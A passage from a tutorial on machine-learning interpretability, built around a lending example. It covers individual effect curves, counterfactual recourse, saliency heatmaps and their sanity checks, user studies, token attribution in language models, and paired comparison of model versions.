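An analyst who saw only the average curve would conclude that the model ignores the length of the loan. But with thousands of borrowers, the individual curves start at different heights and are hard to tell apart. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw a centred version, subtracting each curve's starting value so that all curves begin at zero. In this example, A's curve would end at +0.20 and B's at −0.20.

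They found a similar pattern in a trial of 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat, but switching the treatment moved individual predictions by up to three points in either direction, a clinically significant amount. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

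The model might have fitted noise, so Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial datasets in which treatment had the same effect on everyone. They trained a model on each, plotted the results, and placed the real plot among these 19. If the real plot were no different from the others, a viewer would pick it out by luck one time in 20. They thought the real plot stood out clearly, although the test would have been stricter with viewers who had never seen it.

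### Searching for the smallest change that alters a decision

Suppose the lender declines anyone with a score of 0.10 or more, so it turns down the applicant with a score of 0.27. The applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual is a version of an input changed so that the model gives a different output. In this case, it is a similar application with a score below 0.10.

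Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into an optimisation problem. The search looks for the input *x*′ with the lowest value of

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises a score far from the target *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the real application. For each input, the distance is the size of the change divided by the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical borrower is from the median. Suppose this deviation is £8,000 for income, £3,000 for loan size and £4,000 for debts. Suppose also that the applicant owes £12,000.

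| Change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0 |
| Borrow £5,000 instead of £8,000 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Repay £8,000 of debts | 0.09 | 2 |
| Borrow £5,000 and repay £4,000 of debts | 0.09 | 2 |
| Earn £47,000 | 0.09 | 2 |

If the weight λ is too small, the search can return a change that still leads to a refusal. With a target of 0.09 and λ at 50, the smaller loan has the lowest total, 50 × 0.10² + 1 = 1.5, but its score of 0.19 still means a refusal. With λ at 200, its total rises to 3, while the last three rows stay at 2. The search therefore raises λ in steps until the result is close enough to the target.

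The last three rows are equally close to the application and equally true of the model. The starting point determines which one the search returns, so Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and suggest offering people more than one answer.

The table leaves out missed payments because the applicant can't undo them. Including them would also make the distance formula divide by zero if more than half of the borrowers have no missed payments, because the median absolute deviation would then be zero.

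*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists the usual requirements for a counterfactual. Besides changing the output, it should stay close to the original, change few inputs, have realistic values and change only what the person can change. Wachter and colleagues showed that a search without such limits can return impossible values. They used a model of law students' first-year grades, with race recorded as 0 or 1, and the search returned values for race such as −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 and measured distance without adjusting for each input's range, the search proposed grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Dividing each input's distance by its median absolute deviation fixed the grades. The counterfactuals for black students still changed their race to white, which showed that the model used race, although a counterfactual that left race unchanged wouldn't have shown that the model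 ignored it.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) searched for several counterfactuals at once and added a reward for differences between them. For two counterfactuals at distance *D* from each other, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)², which is zero if they are identical. More varied counterfactuals tend to be farther from the original input.

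In one example, an applicant to LendingClub, an online lender, had an income of $69,996 and a loan grade of D. A program found four versions of the application for which the model predicted repayment. One nearly doubled the income, to $130,572, and another lowered it to $61,477. All four raised the loan grade, which LendingClub assigns, so the applicant could not achieve any of them alone. One also shortened the applicant's credit history from 26 years to 23.

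The program lets users fix an input or limit its range, which would rule out some of these suggestions. It handles links between inputs less easily. On census data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues filtered these out afterwards.

Both searches follow the model's gradient, so they don't suit the lender's boosted trees, whose output changes in steps. The lender's analyst could instead try combinations of realistic values and, among those that give the desired prediction, keep the ones closest to the original input.

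### Sliders and similar cases

Prospector, an early interactive tool, draws a bar for each input and colours it by the predicted risk at each value. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes how an analyst drags a marker along a bar and watches the prediction change. The tool can also mark suggested changes, and it greys out values known to be impossible.

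In one medical model, predicted risk should have risen with blood glucose, but Prospector's partial dependence curve showed a dip at average levels. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly the average value, because software had used it to fill in missing test results. The model therefore mostly treated average glucose as a sign of a missing test.

Google's What-If Tool also lets the user edit a case and run the model again. To find a counterfactual, it searches the loaded data for the most similar real case with a different prediction. The counterfactual is therefore realistic, but it may differ greatly from the original case. In an example from *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), a neural network predicts whether people earn at least $50,000. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the predicted chance from 0.336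 to 0.991. But the most similar person predicted to earn that much had no capital gains.

The partial dependence curve explained the contradiction. The network associated small gains with low income and large gains with high income, but did not strongly associate zero, the value for 90% of people, with either. An analyst could easily miss the dip at small gains, because by default the tool computes only ten evenly spaced points, which are about $11,000 apart when gains range up to $100,000.

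Wexler and colleagues also report that a researcher at a large technology company varied an input that should have affected the prediction and got a completely flat curve. The curve was flat for every case the researcher tried, so opposite effects canceling out across cases could not explain it. A bug was keeping the input from reaching the model in use.

In another case, MIT students trained a model to imitate the Boston police's decisions to search or frisk people, using records from 2011 to 2015. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students had not planned to study individual officers. Because their finding is about a model of the records, it can't by itself show why officers decided as they did. These cases show that the tool can reveal faults and surprises, but Wexler and colleagues did not compare it with other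 methods.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Changing one input at a time can create unrealistic cases, just as SHAP does when it mixes inputs from different borrowers. For example, if the lender's table includes both income and debt-to-income ratio, raising the income without adjusting the ratio creates an application with inconsistent figures.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) used artificial data to show how a model can go wrong on unusual combinations of inputs. They generated two strongly correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest nearly ignored the irrelevant input where there was data, but its predictions depended on both inputs for unusual combinations, such as a high value of one with a low value of the other.

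The same problem affects permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across cases and measures how much the error grows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling can create impossible cases, such as a child who is retired. In a simulation by Hooker and Mentch with ten inputs, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above three others that mattered just as much. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly because they extend the same straight line everywhere.

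Hooker and Mentch suggest removing an input and retraining the model, among other remedies. Retraining without income would show the lender whether income improves predictions, but not how the current model uses it.

A simpler precaution is to mark the input's real value on each curve, as Goldstein and colleagues do. In their model of white wine quality, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose again. The rising part had no marks, so no wine in the data supported it.

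*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) averages the model's predictions over real cases only, so it never creates an impossible case, such as a winter record with the month set to July. To explain a prediction of bicycle rentals on a winter weekend, it draws the average prediction for each hour, then redraws the curve for weekends, then for winter weekends. When few cases match, it uses at least 50 of the most similar ones and shows how similar they are.

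The drawback is that real cases differ in more than one way. First-class passengers on the Titanic probably had other advantages, which also affect FINCH's curve for class. Like the conditional version of SHAP, FINCH can therefore make an input look important when the model ignores it. For example, its curve for postcode could slope because postcode is correlated with income, even though an individual curve for postcode would be flat.

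FINCH can also separate an added input's overall effect from its interaction with the others. A dotted line shows the previous curve moved up or down by the overall effect, and the gap between this line and the new curve is the interaction. For example, winter lowers rentals overall, but even more in the morning. All five machine-learning experts in Kleinau and colleagues' study struggled with this display, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They still gave the tool a high usability score, 82 out of 100, so a high score is poor evidence that people understand every display.

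### Letting one change affect the other inputs

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) handles linked inputs with a causal model, drawn as a network of arrows from causes to effects. In its housing example, a district's distance from the city affects its industry, which affects property tax, which affects house prices. When the user changes the distance, the tool updates the rest. If the user sets property tax directly, the arrows leading into it fade, because its causes can no longer change it.

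Hoque and Mueller asked 18 people with no machine-learning expertise to reach a target prediction, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, by making few, small changes to the inputs. Each person used a simplified Outcome-Explorer for one task and SHAP's charts for another, with the same kind of causal model behind both. With Outcome-Explorer, they made an average of 3.00 changes to inputs that could not affect the result, 47% fewer than the 5.68 they made with SHAP.

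SHAP's charts also gave those inputs zero importance, but participants tried changing them anyway, partly because they suspected indirect effects. Outcome-Explorer's arrows apparently made the lack of an effect clearer, but they did not make people significantly more efficient overall. Participants averaged 10.21 changes in total with Outcome-Explorer and 12.74 with SHAP, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust did not improve either.

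The full tool has a "realism meter", which the study left out. It sorts past cases into overlapping groups and rates a new case as common if it very probably belongs to one group rather than another. This rating can be badly wrong for extreme cases. If one group of borrowers earns about £25,000 and another about £60,000, with the same spread, an income of £500,000 almost certainly belongs to the second group, so the meter rates it as common even though it is far above both. A better meter would count how many past cases are near the new one.

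### Lowering the score or lowering the risk

Deleting missed payments from the file would lower an applicant's score but not the risk of default, and the same is true of some changes that applicants can make themselves. For example, if borrowers who give "home improvement" as the purpose of a loan default less often than others, writing those words on the form may lower the score. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives a similar example from hiring, where adding keywords to a CV can get a candidate a better rating from a model without making the candidate more able.

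Such advice may also stop working. If many applicants change the stated purpose, it will no longer predict default, and a retrained model will give it less weight. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) therefore proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further by designing the model and the advice together, so that applicants have less reason to game the model.

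*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares three kinds of advice. An ordinary counterfactual is the closest input with a different prediction. Causal recourse is the easiest action that will probably change the prediction, taking into account its effects on other inputs. Improvement-focused recourse is the easiest action that will probably make the applicant creditworthy. Both kinds of recourse require some knowledge of cause and effect.

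Wachter and colleagues defend the simple version by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. Counterfactuals also help people check their records. If the lender's file wrongly lists two missed payments, an applicant who learns that the score would be 0.08 without them has good reason to contest the refusal. Counterfactual explanations should therefore include inputs that nobody can change, even though those inputs are useless as advice.

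According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), the closest-point definition remains popular in research, but a counterfactual needs other properties to be a reasonable recommendation, such as still working after a model update. An applicant might take two years to repay £8,000 of debts, and by then the lender may have a new model. Unless the lender will honour the old result, it should tell the applicant that a score of 0.09 today does not guarantee a loan later.

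## Highlighting the parts of an image or text behind a prediction

The lender also has a neural network that reads scanned payslips and estimates the chance that someone has altered them. Suppose it gives a score of 0.92 to a scan 800 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high. A chart with one bar per input would need 800,000 bars. A heatmap instead shows the attribution as colour over the scan, so a loan officer can see whether the colour lies on the net pay or on a coffee stain.

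### How to make a heatmap

The quickest method uses the input gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score *S* changes with the brightness *x* of a pixel. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation developers use in training, gives the gradient for every pixel.

A pixel can matter and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose the score rises in step with a pixel's value until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the pixel's value is 2, a tiny change has no effect, although the pixel alone produced the score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image *x̄*, moving to the real image in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

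IG(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this average by the pixel's value of 2 gives 1, the full score.

The baseline is typically all zeros, which often means a black image. A pixel that equals the baseline gets no attribution, because *x* − *x̄* is zero. On a payslip, the black digits would stay uncoloured and the attribution would go to the white paper around them. A white baseline would reverse this.

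Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector *k* produces a grid *A*ᵏ that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer and gives each detector a weight, the average gradient of the score over the grid's *Z* cells:

αₖ = (1 / *Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

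Suppose a detector for smudged ink has a weight of 0.5 and a detector for clean print has a weight of −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A cell with strengths of 1 and 6 gets −0.7, which the formula replaces with zero, so the map leaves out evidence that the payslip is genuine. The map is also coarse. With a seven-by-seven grid, each cell covers about 2% of the page, and the software stretches it into a smooth blob that looks more precise than it is.

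Occlusion needs no gradients and works on any model the analyst can query. The analyst covers one part of the scan with a grey square, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and moves the square along. With squares of 50 by 50 pixels, the payslip needs 320 runs. If covering the net pay lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.40, that square gets a value of 0.52. But if the altered figure appears twice on the page, covering either copy alone may leave the score unchanged, which gives both places a value of 0. The model may also treat the grey square itself as a sign of tampering.

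### What smoothing and colour do to the picture

Gradient maps often look like scattered specks. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *N* times, makes a map *E* of each noisy copy and averages them:

SG(*x*) = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ *E*(*x* + *g*ᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is the noise in copy *i*. Smoothing changes nothing for a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere. With a neural network, adding more noise usually makes the picture cleaner, but it shows how the model behaves on noisy scans and may be less accurate for the original scan.

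Before colouring a map, software usually divides every value by the largest, so the strongest pixel always gets the strongest colour. A map whose largest attribution is 0.005 then looks as vivid as one whose largest is 0.5. A single extreme pixel can also make the rest of the map look empty. Some tools avoid this by capping the top values, which hides how extreme they were.

Many maps show the size of each attribution but not its sign, so pixels that raised the score have the same colour as pixels that lowered it. A diverging scale, such as red for positive and blue for negative, distinguishes them.

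### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's score. The analyst removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and tracks the score. If removing the top 5% lowers the payslip's score from 0.92 to 0.30, while removing a random 5% lowers it only to 0.88, then the score depends on pixels that the map highlighted.

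*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with such tests. An image full of holes is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because the image is strange. A variant called ROAR retrains the model after each removal to rule this out. But retraining produces a new model, so ROAR measures how much useful information the remaining pixels contain and may not describe what the lender's model used.

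The other problem is that a deletion test must replace removed pixels with some value, such as grey, which favors heatmap methods that use the same value internally. Occlusion with grey squares, for example, should do well in a test that paints pixels grey. An analyst comparing methods should repeat the test with other replacements, such as a blurred copy of the image.

### Scrambling the model

A randomisation test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked back, redrawing the heatmaps after each step. Since random weights contain nothing learned from data, the maps should change.

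Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random, but guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each step back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model.

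The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept the signs of the values. Maps without signs still resembled the originals after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and in a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible. When the signs were kept, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird remains visible even when the gradients are random.

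Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The networks could only guess on new images, yet their integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still traced the digits. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for finding faults in a model, since it would produce much the same picture for a faulty model as for a working one. Passing them is little evidence that a method is useful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because new weights would produce new speckle.

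Whether a method fails a sanity check may depend on the images. In most photographs, one object fills the centre, so a map of its edges looks right whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. For other methods, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees with the original results. It found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights.

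### Predicting the model after seeing heatmaps

Even if a heatmap passes every such test, people might learn nothing from it. Colin and colleagues used a forward simulation test to measure what people learned. They collected data online from 1,150 people and analysed the data from about 240 for each of three image classifiers. Participants saw 15 images with the classifier's predictions, in three rounds of five. Some also saw heatmaps, some saw no maps, and some saw maps of eye-catching regions that did not depend on the classifier. After each round, participants predicted the classifier's output on seven new images, without heatmaps.

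The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Task | Unrelated map | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.20* | 1.34* | 1.22* |
| Two plant families, from leaves | 1.02 | 1.13* | 1.11* | 1.13* | 1.10 | 1.10 |
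| Kit fox or red fox | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and heatmaps made this easy to see. By the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted its output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. No method helped on the fox images, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

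Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which regions a classifier uses but not which features within them. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. Their finding that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, so the fox task may have been harder for some other reason.

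### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

For the loan officer, the more practical question is whether the payslip model is right this time. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can tell from explanations whether a model is right, in 19 small studies with 950 people in total. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

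Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three models with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of an image, and its heatmap shows that evidence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with example patches from the training photographs. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Explanation | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct answer picked when model was right | Correct answer picked when model was wrong |
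|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When the model was wrong, 53.6% could tell which bird it had chosen, but people picked the correct bird only about as often as they would have by guessing. An officer who gets a convincing heatmap with every payslip may therefore accept more wrong scores.

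*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how these studies presented models that use example patches. The display sorted the patches by class and hid the strength of each match, but such models don't reach decisions that way. Participants also had to give finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. These objections make the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results less certain, but most don't apply to Grad-CAM.

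### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heatmaps helped people notice the shortcut in the husky example because it was visible and they saw it repeatedly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also reveal shortcuts that people aren't looking for. They trained models on images with planted cues, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model used a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class linked to the cue, they counted the model as faulty.

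Heatmaps highlighted the tag both when a faulty model used it and when a sound model ignored it. On dog photographs, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Heatmaps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the faulty model and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the sound one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, no heatmap method revealed it reliably.

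They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they would be to recommend using dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only predictions.

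The control group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Among people who didn't know about the cues, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale rather than a rejection. Among those who knew which cues to look for, only TCAV lowered it to 2. SmoothGrad may have made people a little more cautious, since those who saw it without knowing about the cues gave the sound model a 4. People shown the influential training images gave both models a 3, so the images did not help them tell the two apart.

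*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing how well methods of every type do this. But even if a heatmap contains a sign of the cue, someone has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

The lender can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a suspicion directly. Suppose several heatmaps highlight the logo of one payroll company. The analyst can paste the logo onto 200 payslips that the model classified as genuine and count how many it now flags. If it flags 170, the model relies on the logo, but if it flags only 3, the logo hardly matters, even if it is bright on the heatmaps.

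### Comparing explanations with a plain grid of images

An analyst could also look for shortcuts without any explanation method, by sorting images by the model's score. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with two newer methods. They created Two4Two, a set of images of two imaginary block animals. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also made colour and block shape help predict which animal was shown. Because they could change one property at a time, they knew how strongly the model used each one.

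Participants rated five properties, such as leg position and background, as relevant or irrelevant to the model. One group saw 50 images arranged in columns from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which each animal gradually changed until the model's prediction changed. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, with the matching regions highlighted. The researchers collected 240 responses and analysed 192.

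People shown the plain grid answered 80.8% of questions correctly and people shown counterfactuals 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People shown concepts got about 32% right, worse than guessing. Many expected the method to highlight a relevant part completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal, so the highlight could have referred to its colour, shape or posture.

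Counterfactuals did help with colour, which 82% of the people who saw them identified as relevant, compared with 59% of those who saw the grid. But they did worse than the grid on the background, which the model barely used. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that it mattered. The study did not test ordinary heatmaps, but a grid of sorted images is so easy to make that heatmaps, like any more complicated display, should have to beat it.

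### Explanations built into the model

Scanned documents may suit highlighting better than birds or block animals, because a person can read the highlighted part. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about documents. For example, given a payslip and the question "What is the net pay?", the model first makes a heatmap of relevant areas. It uses the heatmap to draw a box where it expects to find the answer, crops the page to that box, and reads the answer from the crop alone.

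The last step has no access to the page outside the box, so the box is faithful in a way that a post-hoc heatmap can't guarantee. If the model answers £25,680 and the box surrounds the total for the year, the officer can see what went wrong. But the box doesn't explain why the model selected that place.

The heatmap is less closely connected to the answer. When Indrehus and colleagues erased the parts of it that agreed with a separate relevance map, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.1%, so the model uses the heatmap but often doesn't depend on it. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they also erased what the network had recorded about those parts of the page, but this larger drop is less informative because any model would do worse without the relevant text.

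Seventeen people tried the system. They recognised 88% of its right answers as right and 91% of its wrong answers as wrong. When they saw the page, heatmap and box without the model's answer, they found the correct answer in 88% of cases where the model had been right and 15% where it had been wrong. These figures are far better than those in HIVE, but there was no comparison group without the explanations, and participants could often have read the answer on the page themselves. Each part of the test used only two wrong predictions. Participants found the box more helpful than the heatmap, rating them 6.2 and 4.4 out of 7 when the model was right.

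Limiting the model to the box makes it less accurate. On the larger of two document datasets, CoExVQA got 61% of answers exactly right, compared with 43% for an earlier explainable model and 80% for an ordinary one. A lender might accept that loss if it checks every answer by hand, but probably should not if it checks few of them.

### Drawing the evidence as a sketch

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that heatmaps show where the important features of an image are but not what they are. Its program explains predictions about facial expressions by drawing those features, such as a raised eyebrow or a wrinkled nose, in a few dozen pen strokes. The program starts with lines in the parts of the photograph that influenced the prediction, then adjusts them to resemble both the photograph and the predicted expression.

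In an experiment, 176 people saw images for between 33 and 167 milliseconds and then named the facial expression. At 33 milliseconds, they named the model's predicted expression more often from sketches than from the original photographs. Heatmaps did worst at every duration. When they saw the images for slightly longer, people also remembered more facial details from the sketches than from simple outlines or heatmaps.

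The comparison put heatmaps at a disadvantage because they appeared without the photograph underneath. Heatmaps laid over the photograph did better, though people still remembered fewer details from them than from sketches. Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly people could recognise the prediction, but did not test whether they could find errors. Sketches might even make errors harder to find. If the model mistakes a sad face for a disgusted one, the program adjusts the strokes to look more like disgust, so the sketch could convincingly show the wrong emotion.

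### Highlighting words in a language model's input

Heatmaps also work on text. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a tool can colour each token by its gradient or by how much the output changes without it. If the lender's letter-reading model sorts letters into "hardship" and "other", the tool has a single output to explain for each letter, and might highlight "redundant" in "I was made redundant in March".

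The cautions about images also apply to text. Krishna and colleagues found that different methods ranked the words of news articles very differently. Adebayo and colleagues cite research in which Bastings and co-authors planted shortcuts in text classifiers. The methods that found the shortcuts varied with the task and the type of shortcut.

A language model that writes a long answer is harder to explain, because it chooses one token at a time. The log-probability of an answer with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is a sum with one term per token:

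log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | prompt, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

Each token of the answer has its own heatmap. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 300 produce 300 heatmaps, with about 345,000 coloured tokens in total. Interactive tools usually let the analyst click on one word of the answer and colour only the text that influenced it. This works well for a name or a figure that the model copied from the prompt, because the tool often highlights the source.

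Highlighting works less well for a conclusion. Suppose the model reads an applicant's letter and writes, "Her income has fallen by 40%, so I recommend declining the loan." The word "declining" may depend mostly on "fallen by 40%", which the model has just written. The heatmap would then highlight the model's own words, and the analyst would have to click back through the answer to find which part of the letter led to them.

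Adding up the 300 heatmaps doesn't solve the problem, because the total explains why the model used this exact wording, including its commas and polite phrases. Removing a sentence from the letter might make that wording much less likely without changing the recommendation, which the model would give in other words.

The lender can test what affects the model's recommendation instead of what affects its wording. The analyst could generate 20 answers from the full letter and 20 from a copy without the sentence about redundancy, then count the recommendations to decline in each set. If the count drops from 16 to 5, the sentence affects the recommendation. This takes more computing than a heatmap, and somebody has to choose which sentences to remove, but it answers the lender's question.

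### Turning internal activity into text

Some tools describe a network's internal activity in words. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) does this for an image classifier. For each prediction, the program finds the five pattern detectors that contributed most and collects the images each detector responds to most strongly. A language model then names what those images have in common, relates the pattern to the highlighted part of the image being classified, and writes a summary.

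In one example, the classifier identified a lizard as an American chameleon. The summary attributed 40.62% of the prediction to a detector for lizards and 21.29% to one for long green leaves, which it described as the animal's natural habitat. The summary's five percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the selected detectors' contribution and leave out the rest of the network. The mention of habitat also makes the leaves sound like a good reason for the prediction, but a classifier that relies on leaves might fail on a chameleon in a cage. The language model that wrote the summary had instructions to look for such associations, and it could produce a plausible explanation for almost any pair of objects.

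At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers that it never displays. Similar tools translate these numbers into a phrase or sentence about what they represent, which could reveal something the model's answer leaves out. For example, the lender's model might write that it recommends declining a loan because of the applicant's debts, while the translation mentions the applicant's age.

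A translation can sound plausible and still be wrong, so the analyst should treat it as a lead to investigate. If it mentions the applicant's age, the analyst can change the age in the letter, generate new answers and see whether the recommendation changes. The lender needs access to the model's internal values to get a translation. A firm that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks that access, but it can still test the model by changing the letter.

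## Comparing the outputs of two models

Suppose the lender's developers train a new version of the loan model and run it on the same 10,000 applications. With the cut-off at 0.5, errors fall from 700 to 650. Because both versions scored the same applications, the analyst can pair the two results for each one.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,100 | 200 |
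| Old version wrong | 250 | 450 |

The new version fixed 250 errors and made 200 that the old version had avoided. The other 9,550 cases can't help decide which version is better, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 450 that changed. If the two versions were equally accurate, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, like 450 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

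(250 − 200)² / (250 + 200) = 5.56

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02), so the improvement is probably real. An analyst who compared the two error rates as if they came from different borrowers would get *p* ≈ 0.16 and might miss the improvement.

### New errors in a better model

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the 200 new errors negative flips and the 250 fixes positive flips. It defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that went from right to wrong, which is 2% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 200 / 9,300, or 2.2%.

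Negative flips hinder the adoption of a new model even when it is more accurate overall, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). Loan officers, for example, learn from experience where a model is weak. If the old version was reliable for pensioners, an officer has little reason to double-check a pensioner's score, so a new error there is more likely to go unnoticed than a familiar one.

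The new version's 200 new errors may also cost more than its 250 fixes save. Suppose 150 of the new errors are missed defaults and 50 are false alarms, while 200 of the fixes are former false alarms and 50 are former missed defaults. If a missed default costs £5,000 and a false alarm costs £500, the fixes save £350,000 and the new errors cost £775,000. A lower cut-off might suit the new version better, so the analyst should compare the two versions at the best cut-off for each.

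To see the changed cases, the analyst can plot each borrower as a point, with the old score on the horizontal axis and the new score on the vertical axis. Lines at 0.5 on both axes divide the plot into four parts, and the 450 changed cases lie in the upper left and lower right. These include even a borrower whose score only went from 0.49 to 0.51, so the analyst should start with the points far from the diagonal, where the two scores differ most.

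Counting fixes and new errors separately in each slice shows who gained and who lost.

| Slice | Cases | Errors fixed | New errors | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 7,800 | 190 | 100 | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Self-employed | 1,200 | 50 | 30 | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Retired | 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 7.0% | 13.0% |

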